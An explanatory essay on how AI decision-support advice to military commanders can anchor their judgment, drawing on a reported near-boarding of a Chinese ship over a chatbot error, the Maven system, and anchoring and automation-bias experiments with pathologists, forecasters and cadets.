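# Presenting AI strategic advice to commanders without anchoring their judgment

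## What does AI advice to a commander consist of, and what can go wrong with it?

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses information or proposes options for a human who keeps the formal power to decide. Simple versions are decades old. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, mentions the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems of the 1980s, whose rule-based programs could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once an operator had activated that mode. Newer systems summarise intelligence, estimate what an adversary will do and suggest a response, and their user may be a general rather than a radar operator. The general still signs the order, but whether it reflects the general's own judgment depends partly on how the advice is worded and ordered, what it leaves out,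 and whether anyone has argued against it first.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US and Israeli war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their account relies on four unnamed people familiar with the episode, and no official body has confirmed it. The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN. Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, had no immediate comment for the AFP dispatch in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

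An analyst at a special operations command had intelligence relating to a Chinese ship's manifest and asked an AI chatbot about it. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other emissions) and gave a wrong answer about the cargo. The analyst did not notice the error, used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it up the chain of command. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the report as "formatted like any other" and says commanders took it to be accurate.

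The US military acted on the report. Two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and one of them, along with a third source, said that military planes were already in the air, according to CNN's story as excerpted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Shortly before the planned operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found that AI had helped to generate it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. One source said the episode "almost started a war". That is one person's judgment about what might have happened, but an armed boarding of a Chinese vessel on false grounds would have been serious even if it hadn't led to war.

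Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that how the officials found the mistake is not public. If a routine check caught it, the review system worked, though late, but if somebody just happened to be suspicious, the next such report might get through. CNN's sources leaned towards the more worrying explanation, saying that comparable errors had happened before and, as The Maritime Executive reports, that the services have no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection.

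Nothing in the report's layout showed the commanders that a chatbot had supplied the central claim. In Schuler's summary of CNN, the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Officers have reason to treat that format as a kind of evidence, because a report that uses it has usually been handled by someone who knows where each statement came from. This report had the format but had not been through that process, and a commander could not have told which statements came from an intercept, which came from the open internet and which came from neither.

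These failures are older than AI and can happen without it, so one should be careful about blaming the software. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers, who did not brief the uncertainty behind their data or even ask where the data came from. The ship report closely fits Schneider's view that AI makes it much easier to feel confident in an assessment while seeing less of its origins.

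### How a staff advises, and where AI comes in

A commander of any large force relies on a staff that follows a set procedure. The US Army uses the military decision-making process, and other services and allied armies use similar procedures. The intelligence section prepares an estimate of the terrain, the weather, the adversary's forces, what those forces could do and what they will probably do. A good estimate also includes the adversary's most dangerous option. Planners then develop several courses of action, each a complete option for carrying out the mission that specifies who does what, where, when and for what purpose. For taking a defended town, one course of action might be a direct assault at dawn and another an encirclement lasting a week.

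The staff next tests each option against the adversary's expected reactions, usually in a wargame. It compares the options on criteria such as risk, speed and casualties, often in a table with a weight for each criterion, and normally recommends one. The commander approves the recommendation, changes it or sends the staff back to work. Commanders also give guidance early on and can question the staff along the way, so they can ask the people behind a recommendation to explain it. Recommending one option also tilts the commander's choice towards it, which officers knew long before headquarters used language models.

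Staffs can now use AI at almost every step of their work. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define a military decision-support system by six functions, which correspond fairly well to that work. The software combines sensor tracks, imagery, intelligence reports, weather, logistics data and even social media feeds into one body of information. It then generates insights tailored to a particular user, which is the function closest to an intelligence estimate. It lets users build their own displays for developing and assessing options. It automates steps that follow a decision, such as drafting situation reports and orders. It also shares the information with other authorised users and exchanges data directly with existing systems, so that nobody has to retype coordinates.

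An early error affects every later step. Once the estimate included nuclear components aboard the ship, even a flawless comparison of courses of action would only have ranked ways to intercept it, when there was no known reason to intercept it at all. Old data can do the same damage as a false inference, and probably did in the American strike on a school in Minab.

The best-known of these systems is the Maven Smart System, a platform from Palantir that combines intelligence and other data for commanders and speeds up targeting. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first experimented with it in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. By 2022, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report, 20 people with Maven could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That efficiency is desirable, but it also means that far fewer people handle the information between the sensor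 and the commander, so fewer have a chance to notice a detail that looks wrong.

Maven has since grown from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all of its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, as quoted in the summary of *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). One platform is easier to learn and keep current than ten, but an officer who used to see two systems disagree has lost an easy warning that one of them was wrong.

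With Maven's help, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every minute and a half, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at the conference Harper covered that US forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, and in the same post that AI tools can reduce hours or days of work to seconds. Both statements can be true, but people who have to make final decisions at that pace have little time to form their own view.

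### A target and a campaign are different kinds of question

Most of what the public knows about these systems concerns targets. Advice about an adversary's intentions or how to run a campaign is different, even when it comes from the same software. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give examples of both. For a tactical air defender, the system would report airborne objects that might be a threat and friendly units available to intercept them. For a combatant commander (the officer in charge of, say, all US forces in the Middle East), it would highlight unusual behaviour by an adversary, assess the risks and suggest ways to mitigate or deter. These examples illustrate possible uses. The two researchers acknowledge that classification limits what outsiders know about current use, and they leave the strategic level to a separate paper. The Pentagon's AI strategy, published in January 2026, sets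 out an official ambition to use AI for decision support from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", as quoted by Schuler.

The difference matters for presentation because targets are easier to check than an adversary's intentions. If the software reports a missile launcher at a grid reference, a drone can look before the strike and another can look afterwards. Over hundreds of targets, a headquarters can learn how often the software is right. Intentions are harder to check because the adversary's leaders may not have made up their minds, and they will respond to whatever the commander does. If the system warns of an attack, the commander reinforces the border and no attack comes, nobody can easily say whether the warning was false or the reinforcement deterred the attack. A commander therefore has much less experience to go on in deciding how far to trust strategic advice, even though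 mistakes at that level do the most harm.

The ship report had elements of both. Its claim was as checkable as any target, because cargo is physical, but its consequences were strategic, namely a confrontation between two nuclear powers.

Good advice on targets can also distract a commander from whether more strikes will help win the war. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that militaries deploy these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that the systems do not address whether more and faster strikes bring victory. Feldstein thinks leaders confused such strikes with victory in Iran, where the fighting was still going on almost nine months after it began. This is one critic's reading, and an outsider can hardly test what leaders believed. But it is plausible that a commander given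 a long and accurate target list would think about which target to strike next rather than whether to keep striking at all.

### Four terms and two ways to fail

Psychologists and engineers have names for the main things that go wrong between a piece of advice and the person who reads it.

Anchoring occurs when a number or answer seen early shifts a later judgment more than its worth as evidence justifies. Suppose a system estimates that an enemy reserve brigade needs 48 hours to reach the front. A commander who would have said 24 hours, based on knowledge of the roads, sees the estimate first and settles on 40. The estimate deserves some weight, since the system may have data the commander lacks. Anchoring is only the part of the shift that the estimate's quality doesn't justify, and measuring that part takes an experiment.

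Automation bias means following an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It takes two forms: acting on the system's errors, and missing what the system fails to flag. An air defence officer makes the first kind of error by firing on a friendly aircraft because the screen labels it hostile, and the second by overlooking a real missile because no alert sounded. Keating calls the ship episode an apparent textbook case. The term fits the analyst, who took a chatbot's answer without catching the mistake, but it fits the commanders less well. If they did not know that AI had produced the claim, they were trusting an intelligence report, as officers do every day, and training them to be sceptical of machines would not have put them on guard.

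Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, rejecting an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. For example, a logistics chief's software might forecast ammunition shortages more accurately than the staff for six months, then make one embarrassing mistake. The chief might then go back to the staff's spreadsheets, which are wrong more often but in familiar ways.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated system gives a 70 percent chance, on a hundred separate occasions, that an enemy unit will move within a day, the unit will move on about seventy of them. If it moves on only fifty, the system is overconfident, and a commander who takes its figures at face value will be too. Calibration is measured over many forecasts, so a single outcome is weak evidence of it. Good calibration also does not guarantee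 that a forecast is useful. Software that repeated the long-run average every morning could be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell a dangerous day from a quiet one.

A commander can therefore fail in two ways, by deferring to bad advice or by discarding good advice. The ship was nearly a case of deference. Keating cites a grimmer example from *+972 Magazine*, which reported that Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system for identifying Hamas targets, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. Discarding good advice gets less press coverage because the harm tends to look like bad luck or ordinary human error. Human judgment without AI has also led to serious mistakes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American airstrike on a hospital in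 Kunduz in 2015 among the errors that large staffs and careful procedures did not prevent.

People who worry about deference to AI often cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a computer's warning of an American missile launch to be false and chose not to alert his superiors. His case supports disbelief only because the warning was false. If the launch had been real, an officer with the same instinct would have withheld warning of a nuclear attack.

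General distrust is a poor remedy for the same reason. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are sound and 20 are not. A sceptical commander who rejects half of them without being able to tell which are which avoids about 10 bad recommendations but loses about 40 good ones. Anything that helps the commander distinguish the bad from the good is more useful. Accepting a bad recommendation and rejecting a good one also rarely do equal harm, and either mistake can be serious in the same case. Boarding the ship on a false report risked a clash with China, but if the report had been true, dismissing it as another chatbot error would have let a shipment of nuclear weapon parts continue.

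## How does a recommendation pull the judgment of the person who reads it?

Anchoring can happen even when the anchor is irrelevant. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100, rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African nations in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then what the percentage was. People who saw 10 estimated 25 percent and people who saw 65 estimated 45 percent, as Collins recounts in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (2025). The whole 20-point gap was bias, because the wheel had no bearing on the answer. An AI recommendation usually has some bearing on the answer, so a commander who moves towards it may be right to do so.

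### Two explanations of anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman themselves attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. People start from the anchor and, if it seems implausible, move away from it until they reach the first value they can accept. For example, if a commander who knows the roads would accept anything from 20 to 40 hours for an enemy brigade's march to the front, they would adjust a system estimate of 48 hours down to 40 and an estimate of 12 hours up to 20. On this account, time and effort should counter anchoring, because a person who keeps adjusting gets past the near edge of the plausible range.

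Strack and Mussweiler pointed out in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997) that this explanation only works when the anchor is implausible. Someone who finds the anchor believable has no obvious reason to start adjusting. Yet an earlier experiment had found anchoring on believable house prices, which ranged from $65,900 to $83,900 when the real asking price was $74,900. Most AI advice that reaches a commander is also believable, so this explanation doesn't cover it.

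Strack and Mussweiler proposed selective accessibility instead. To judge whether the anchor could be right, people call to mind facts that fit it, and those facts then come to mind more easily when they make their own estimate. A commander who reads that an attack will come in four days thinks more about the fuel convoys and the cancelled leave than about the bridging equipment that hasn't arrived. Strack and Mussweiler tested the idea on 32 students with questions about German landmarks. Some students were asked, for example, whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres, and others were given 25 metres. When the next question was about the same dimension, answers after high and low anchors differed by 1.75 standard deviations. When it was about another dimension, such as the gate's width, the difference was only 0.24. If the number alone had caused the effect, changing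 the dimension should not have mattered.

On this account, extra time may not reduce anchoring, since a person could spend it collecting more facts that fit the anchor. The remedy is to look for reasons why the anchor might be wrong, which *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler and Strack, 2000) calls "considering the opposite".

Neither explanation has held up well. Harris and colleagues failed in 2019 to reproduce a key result of selective accessibility, according to FORRT's *The use of category and exemplar knowledge*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) regard that theory as refuted and tested the other, insufficient adjustment, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*. If people stop adjusting too soon, giving them less time should increase anchoring, but it did not do so in four preregistered studies with 898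 participants. The most convincing study gave some people seven seconds per question and others unlimited time. The hurried group answered in about 4 seconds on average and the others in about 10, but the anchors influenced both groups about equally.

The other three are weaker evidence. In one, the people with a deadline did not report feeling more hurried than the rest. In another, the anchors had no effect on anyone, so there was no effect for time pressure to strengthen. The third compared 4 seconds with 10, which doesn't rule out that an hour would help.

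*Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defends both explanations with eye-tracking experiments on 97 and 31 participants. People who had seen an anchor searched pictures and product reviews faster, which the paper attributes to a search for facts that fit the anchor. Anchors further from the truth led to larger adjustments, slower answers and slightly wider pupils, a sign of effort. This evidence is indirect, and people might also search faster simply because the anchor gave them somewhere to start. While the mechanism remains in dispute, any remedy for anchoring needs its own test, however plausible the reasoning behind it.

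### How far should a commander move?

Researchers measure the pull of advice with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgment − first judgment) ÷ (advice − first judgment)

A commander who first estimates 24 hours, reads the system's estimate of 48 and settles on 40 has moved 16 of a possible 24 hours, which gives a weight of 0.67. A weight of 0 means the commander ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it, and a negative value means they moved away from it. The formula is undefined when the first judgment equals the advice and unstable when the two are close. It also requires a record of the first judgment, which a headquarters normally doesn't have because the commander's estimate and the system's tend to be recorded together.

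People typically give advice from other people a weight of about 0.3, according to research reviewed in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites weights of 0.45 for algorithmic advice in one well-known experiment and 0.54 for general practitioners who used an AI system to assess cancer risk. This gap between human and machine advisers did not appear in a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), where participants gave a weight of 0.41 to a personal AI assistant and 0.44 to a human expert.

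None of these figures says whether people moved too far. Averaging several opinions cancels some of their random error, as Yaniv (2012) explains, so a person with a decent adviser should normally move. How far depends on who makes the larger errors. Suppose that neither the commander nor the AI leans systematically one way, and that their errors are independent. If the AI gets weight w, the error variance of the combined estimate is (1 − w)² times the human error variance plus w² times the AI's. That sum is smallest when

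w = human error variance ÷ (human error variance + AI error variance)

When the judges are equally good, the best w is one half, so the usual 0.3 would be too low. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* (Soll, Palley and Rader, 2022) notes that people's best guesses would generally be more accurate if they gave advice more weight. Collins criticizes research on AI on the same grounds, arguing that following an informative system is not a bias and that people more often adjust too far from good advice than not far enough.

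In an invented example, a commander expects an attack in 10 days, with a standard error of 4 days (roughly the typical size of the mistake). The AI's estimate is 4 days, with a standard error of 3. The variances are 16 and 9, so the best weight on the AI's estimate is 16 ÷ 25, or 0.64. The combined estimate is 0.36 × 10 + 0.64 × 4, or about 6.2 days. Its standard error is 2.4 days, smaller than either estimate's alone. The commander is therefore right to move almost four days towards the AI's estimate.

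### Counting the same advice twice

Now suppose the commander reads the AI's answer of 4 days first. The commander then makes an estimate that feels independent, but it is 7 days instead of the 10 they would have given without help. Knowing that the AI deserves a weight of 0.64, the commander moves 64% of the way from 7 to 4 and ends at about 5.1 days. Measured from 10, the AI's effective weight is 4.9 ÷ 6, or 0.82, because its advice influenced both the initial estimate and the adjustment.

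A commander who had stopped at 7 would have counted the advice once, at a weight of 0.5. Reading the AI's advice first leads to double counting only if the commander then treats their "own" view as separate evidence.

If the stated standard errors are right, double counting reduces average accuracy only slightly, raising the standard error of the combined estimate from 2.4 days to 2.6. The larger problem is that it hides disagreement. An estimate of 10 days against one of 4 would make most staffs ask what one side knows that the other doesn't, whereas 7 against 4 looks like rough agreement. Double counting also passes on more of the AI's mistakes. If the system's real standard error is 8 days, far worse than advertised, weighting its estimate at 0.64 gives a combined standard error of 5.3 days. Double counting raises the weight to 0.82 and the standard error to 6.6 days, compared with 4 for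 the commander alone.

Reading advice first can push people away from it. In the five studies reported in *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015), people who saw advice before forming an opinion adjusted away from it, and fewer of them ended close to it than people who had judged independently first. So the commander's 7 is one of several possible results. Asking for the commander's judgment before showing the advice would at least record the 10.

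The best-weight formula also assumes independent errors, which is often false in a headquarters. If the commander's estimate of 10 days and the AI's estimate of 4 both draw on the same intercepted messages, a planted message misleads both. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the best combination has a standard error of 2.9 days, barely below the AI's 3 alone. A commander who treats the two estimates as independent will think the standard error is 2.4 days. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows in theory that extra information never harms a perfectly rational decision-maker but can harm one who misjudges how much of it overlaps with what they already know.

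*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that Agarwal and colleagues found AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and also overlooked how far the predictions depended on information they already had. They seem to have underused the advice while also double-counting the information it shared with their own.

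Reif, Larrick and Soll found in *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice* (2024) that people who include their own guess when asking for advice gain less from averaging the answers, because the guess gives the answers a shared source of error. An officer who asks a chatbot "We expect an attack in ten days, do you agree?" may well get a less independent answer than one who asks when the attack will come.

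### Pathologists with and without AI

The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues measured both automation bias and the weight that specialists gave to a working AI system. Its 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of a pathology staff, and more than half had over 15 years of experience. Each estimated what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later they repeated the task on the same images with the AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

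The AI reduced the typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25 percent, the share of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test requires. In 67 of the 560 AI-aided judgments, an expert switched to the AI's side of that threshold. Twenty-nine of those switches corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one. The study counts those 38, about 7 percent of the AI-aided judgments, as automation bias.

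That rate understates the chance that wrong advice will mislead an expert who started out right, because the 560 judgments also include those where the AI was right and those where the expert was wrong to begin with. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with deliberately wrong AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the inexperienced.

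Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring by fitting each final estimate as a weighted sum of the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.74 when its estimate was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The experts could apparently tell good advice from bad to some extent, but bad advice still shifted their estimates.

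These weights are probably too high, because no group did the second round without AI. People who estimate the same image twice give somewhat different answers, and after a bad first guess the second is likely to be nearer the truth. Because the AI's figure was often near the truth too, some second answers would have moved towards that figure even if nobody had seen it. The same problem inflates the contrast between 0.74 and 0.30, and a few of the 38 harmful switches may have been ordinary inconsistency.

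The researchers call the 0.44 an anchoring effect, but the number doesn't measure how much of that pull was unjustified. Some of it may have been justified, because two equally accurate judges should each get a weight of 0.5, and the experts' accuracy improved.

### Does time pressure make it worse?

The weight participants gave the AI's advice rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under the countdown. Harmful switches occurred in 19 of 280 judgments with the countdown and 19 without. The errors in those cases were larger with the countdown, at 27.8 percentage points against 19.4, but the difference may be due to chance because there were few cases and the errors varied widely.

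Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure strengthens anchoring, but the experts may have had good reason to rely more on the AI. The countdown also made their unaided estimates worse, and under the best-weight formula, someone whose own judgment has become less reliable should give the adviser more weight. If 0.41 was the right weight without the countdown, the drop in the experts' own accuracy would raise it to about 0.47, almost exactly the weight they gave the AI under time pressure. This calculation is rough because it treats average error as if it were a standard error, but it shows that relying more on AI under pressure need not mean more bias. This explanation would also fit with the failure of Röseler and colleagues to find any effect of time on uninformative anchors.

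Collins discusses an older study by Rastogi and colleagues in which online workers predicted, with AI help, whether students would pass a course. Workers given 25 seconds rejected wrong recommendations more often than workers given 10. Collins finds this unconvincing. The result was barely significant, and the experimenters told workers that the AI was 85 percent accurate but arranged for it to be right on only 58 percent of the test cases. In a second experiment, each change that made workers less likely to follow wrong advice also made them less likely to follow right advice, so overall performance hardly changed.

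Extra time is therefore useful to a commander mainly for what the staff can do with it, such as calling the unit that produced the original report. There is little reason to expect the number's pull on the commander's judgment to fade with time alone.

### Forecasts for the Olympics

Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, assigned advice at random, which avoided the main weakness of the pathology study. Before the 2024 Olympics, they asked 273 people, many of them involved in the sports concerned, to estimate teams' chances of winning 70 football, handball and hockey matches. Participants made some estimates without help and others after seeing a probability labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. The researchers had made up all of these probabilities, setting some a little above a realistic value and others a little below, with about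 15 percentage points between the high and low figures.

Forecasts were 4.75 points higher with the higher figures than with the lower ones, a shift of about a third of the difference between the figures. Whether the figure was labeled AI or expert made no statistically significant difference, though people were slightly more confident in forecasts they had made with an "AI" figure. About half of the participants said afterwards that neither source had been helpful, but the figures had still moved their forecasts by 2.7 points. A commander's sincere statement that the software made no difference is therefore weak evidence that their judgment was unaffected.

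The researchers did not preregister the study, and participants had nothing to gain or lose from their forecasts. The study also shows that a recommendation can pull people's judgment without making it worse. Participants who forecast without help overrated the teams they were asked about, so the deliberately low figures brought the average forecast closer to the betting odds.

### How far do these people resemble commanders?

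Like commanders, pathologists are experienced professionals who work from ambiguous evidence, often in a hurry, and their estimates can trigger or prevent an action once they cross a threshold. In the experiment, more experienced participants relied less on the AI. The same may be true of senior officers, but they would then also discard more good advice.

Most of the differences between pathologists and commanders suggest that commanders are easier to mislead. A pathologist can check a recommendation by looking at the tissue and counting. A commander usually sees a summary prepared by other people or programs, as in the case of the Chinese ship, and can't check it by looking more closely. Pathologists also see thousands of slides over a career and eventually learn the correct answer for some of them. But a commander has a staff to argue with and usually has more than ten seconds to decide.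 An experiment at West Point has since tested military users directly.

Judges may be a closer comparison, since a sentence, like a campaign plan, can't be checked against a correct answer. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack's *Anchoring effect* describes a study in which judges considered a prosecutor's demand of either 34 or 12 months for the same crime. Those who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer, more than a third of the difference between the demands. This happened even though the "prosecutor" was a computer science student and the judges had the training to discount the number.

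All of these experiments asked for a number, or a choice between fixed answers. A commander may have to choose between an assault and an encirclement, where the weight of advice can't be calculated because the options aren't numbers. A commander can also withhold judgment and send out another reconnaissance flight. AI advice may make that less likely. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants withheld judgment about 35 percent of the time without AI advice and 1 percent of the time with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7 percent.

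## Do military users follow AI too readily or too little?

Experiments on pathologists and sports forecasters provide only indirect evidence about officers. Several researchers have now run similar experiments on soldiers and cadets. They found less blind deference than accounts of "rubber stamp" targeting in Gaza would suggest, though this is partly because of how they counted deference.

### Identifying aircraft at West Point

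The most informative of these experiments reuses a task from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants looked at a picture of an aeroplane for a few seconds and said whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received a recommendation and could change their answer. After AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI overrate their understanding of it. But they counted every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so their results don't show which groups followed AI too readily.

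In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants learned to tell the aircraft apart by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures with immediate feedback and no time limit, then completed ten timed rounds in which some of these features were partly or fully hidden. After giving a first answer, they usually received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being tested. They could then keep or change their answer. The experimenters decided at random whether each recommendation was right, so the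 advice was no more accurate than a coin toss, but participants did not know this.

Kahn and colleagues looked for errors only in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials (20 of 516), compared with 9.0 percent (143 of 1,592) for participants from the public.

The paper also gives rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, from a regression that includes only the trials with wrong advice. The lower rates above, like the pathologists' 7 percent, appear to be shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, good or bad. If half of the recommendations were wrong, cadets made 20 errors in about 258 trials with wrong advice, or 7.8 percent, and the public made 143 in about 796, or 18 percent. These differ slightly from the regression's rates, probably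 because the regression adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, and because some answers are missing. The higher rates matter more to a commander, but they also include people whose first answer was already wrong.

The results for good advice are harder to interpret. According to the paper, cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were much more prone to discount good advice than to accept bad. Like the 3.9 and 9.0 percent, these figures seem to be shares of all the easier trials with AI advice. If only half of those trials had correct advice, the cadets rejected almost nine in ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe. More likely, the paper counts advice as followed only when a participant switched to it, so people who had given the right answer from the start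 would be counted as rejecting the advice.

Cadets' first answers were probably right more often than the public's, so more of their 44 percent would simply be agreement. The matching rates therefore don't show that the two groups are equally averse to algorithms, or that either group is averse at all.

### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including West Point's teaching on AI, gave the cadets better-calibrated trust, though they acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets' attitudes are consistent with this explanation, since they were more excited about AI than the public and saw more uses for it but doubted its accuracy. Among the public, people who thought AI was on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points.

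However, the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aeroplane task has not changed and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably not changed much either. The second claim is doubtful for university-educated people under 26, who were among the most likely to take up chatbots in between. Seeing chatbots invent references might have made people warier, with or without a military education, but using chatbots might also have made them more trusting. The delay could therefore have widened or narrowed the gap. The public sample also came from nine countries, and the regression does not adjust for nationality.

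The cadets got 77 percent of the practice pictures right. The public got 52 percent, hardly better than guessing, since there were only two possible answers. The public may have followed the AI more because they needed more help, or because some of them weren't trying very hard.

The regression offers some evidence against this explanation. Practice scores did not predict who would follow wrong advice, and the gap between cadets and the public remained after the adjustment. But a score out of five is a crude measure of skill. Someone who only guesses has an almost one-in-five chance of getting at least four right, so adjusting for that score removes only part of any real difference in ability.

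The same regression is also evidence against the training explanation. Background in AI did not predict resistance to wrong advice, though it probably would have if learning about AI had protected the cadets. This evidence is weak too, because the index of AI background gives credit for following AI news and using translation apps, which are very different from military training.

Cadets were also more reluctant to change their answers in general. Counting advice from both humans and AI, they switched in 6.5 percent of rounds, compared with 11.6 percent for the public. If the public had switched as rarely as the cadets, and everything else had stayed in proportion, their rate of following wrong AI advice would have been about 5 percent instead of 9. By this rough estimate, general reluctance, which is not in itself a sign of good judgment, accounts for nearly four-fifths of the gap.

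The best evidence that the cadets weren't merely being stubborn is that their switching varied with how the experimenters described the adviser. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when it was described as well tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still undergoing testing. The public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7 and 11.4 percent. The exact rates are less certain than this contrast, because a table in the same paper puts overall switching at 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the public, with no explanation of the discrepancy.

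In this experiment the description was uninformative, since advisers described as well tested were right no more often than the others. Outside the laboratory, a system's test record is usually informative and worth considering. But the result also means that a single sentence about testing can nearly double how often future officers change their minds. Anyone who puts such a sentence next to a recommendation should make sure the testing covered the kind of question the commander is asking. A system tested extensively on identifying vehicles may have no record of predicting what a government will do.

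### Experiments in Israel and Australia

*Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026) used a much more realistic setting. The researchers built a replica of a real military AI targeting system, tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, and found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", according to the abstract in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system. This difference was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no automation bias.

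Calling this pattern aversion assumes that the AI deserved as much trust as the officers. If a soldier has reason to think that human analysts notice civilians whom software misses, approving fewer of the software's strikes is good judgment, especially where many civilians are at risk. The effect of extra detail is ambiguous for a similar reason. Shereshevsky and colleagues see it as a sign of more thoughtful evaluation. They may be right, but detail could also persuade people to approve good and bad strikes alike. To show that detail improves decisions, an experiment would need to include some bad recommendations and check that detail made people less willing to approve them.

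The result is also hard to reconcile with reports that Israeli operators approved suggestions from the targeting system Lavender within seconds. People may be more careful when they know researchers are watching. Kahn and colleagues offer another explanation. They argue that the early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, the operators' psychology mattered less than the orders they were given. If a headquarters tells its staff to act on anything the system rates above a certain threshold, even sceptical staff will follow the system.

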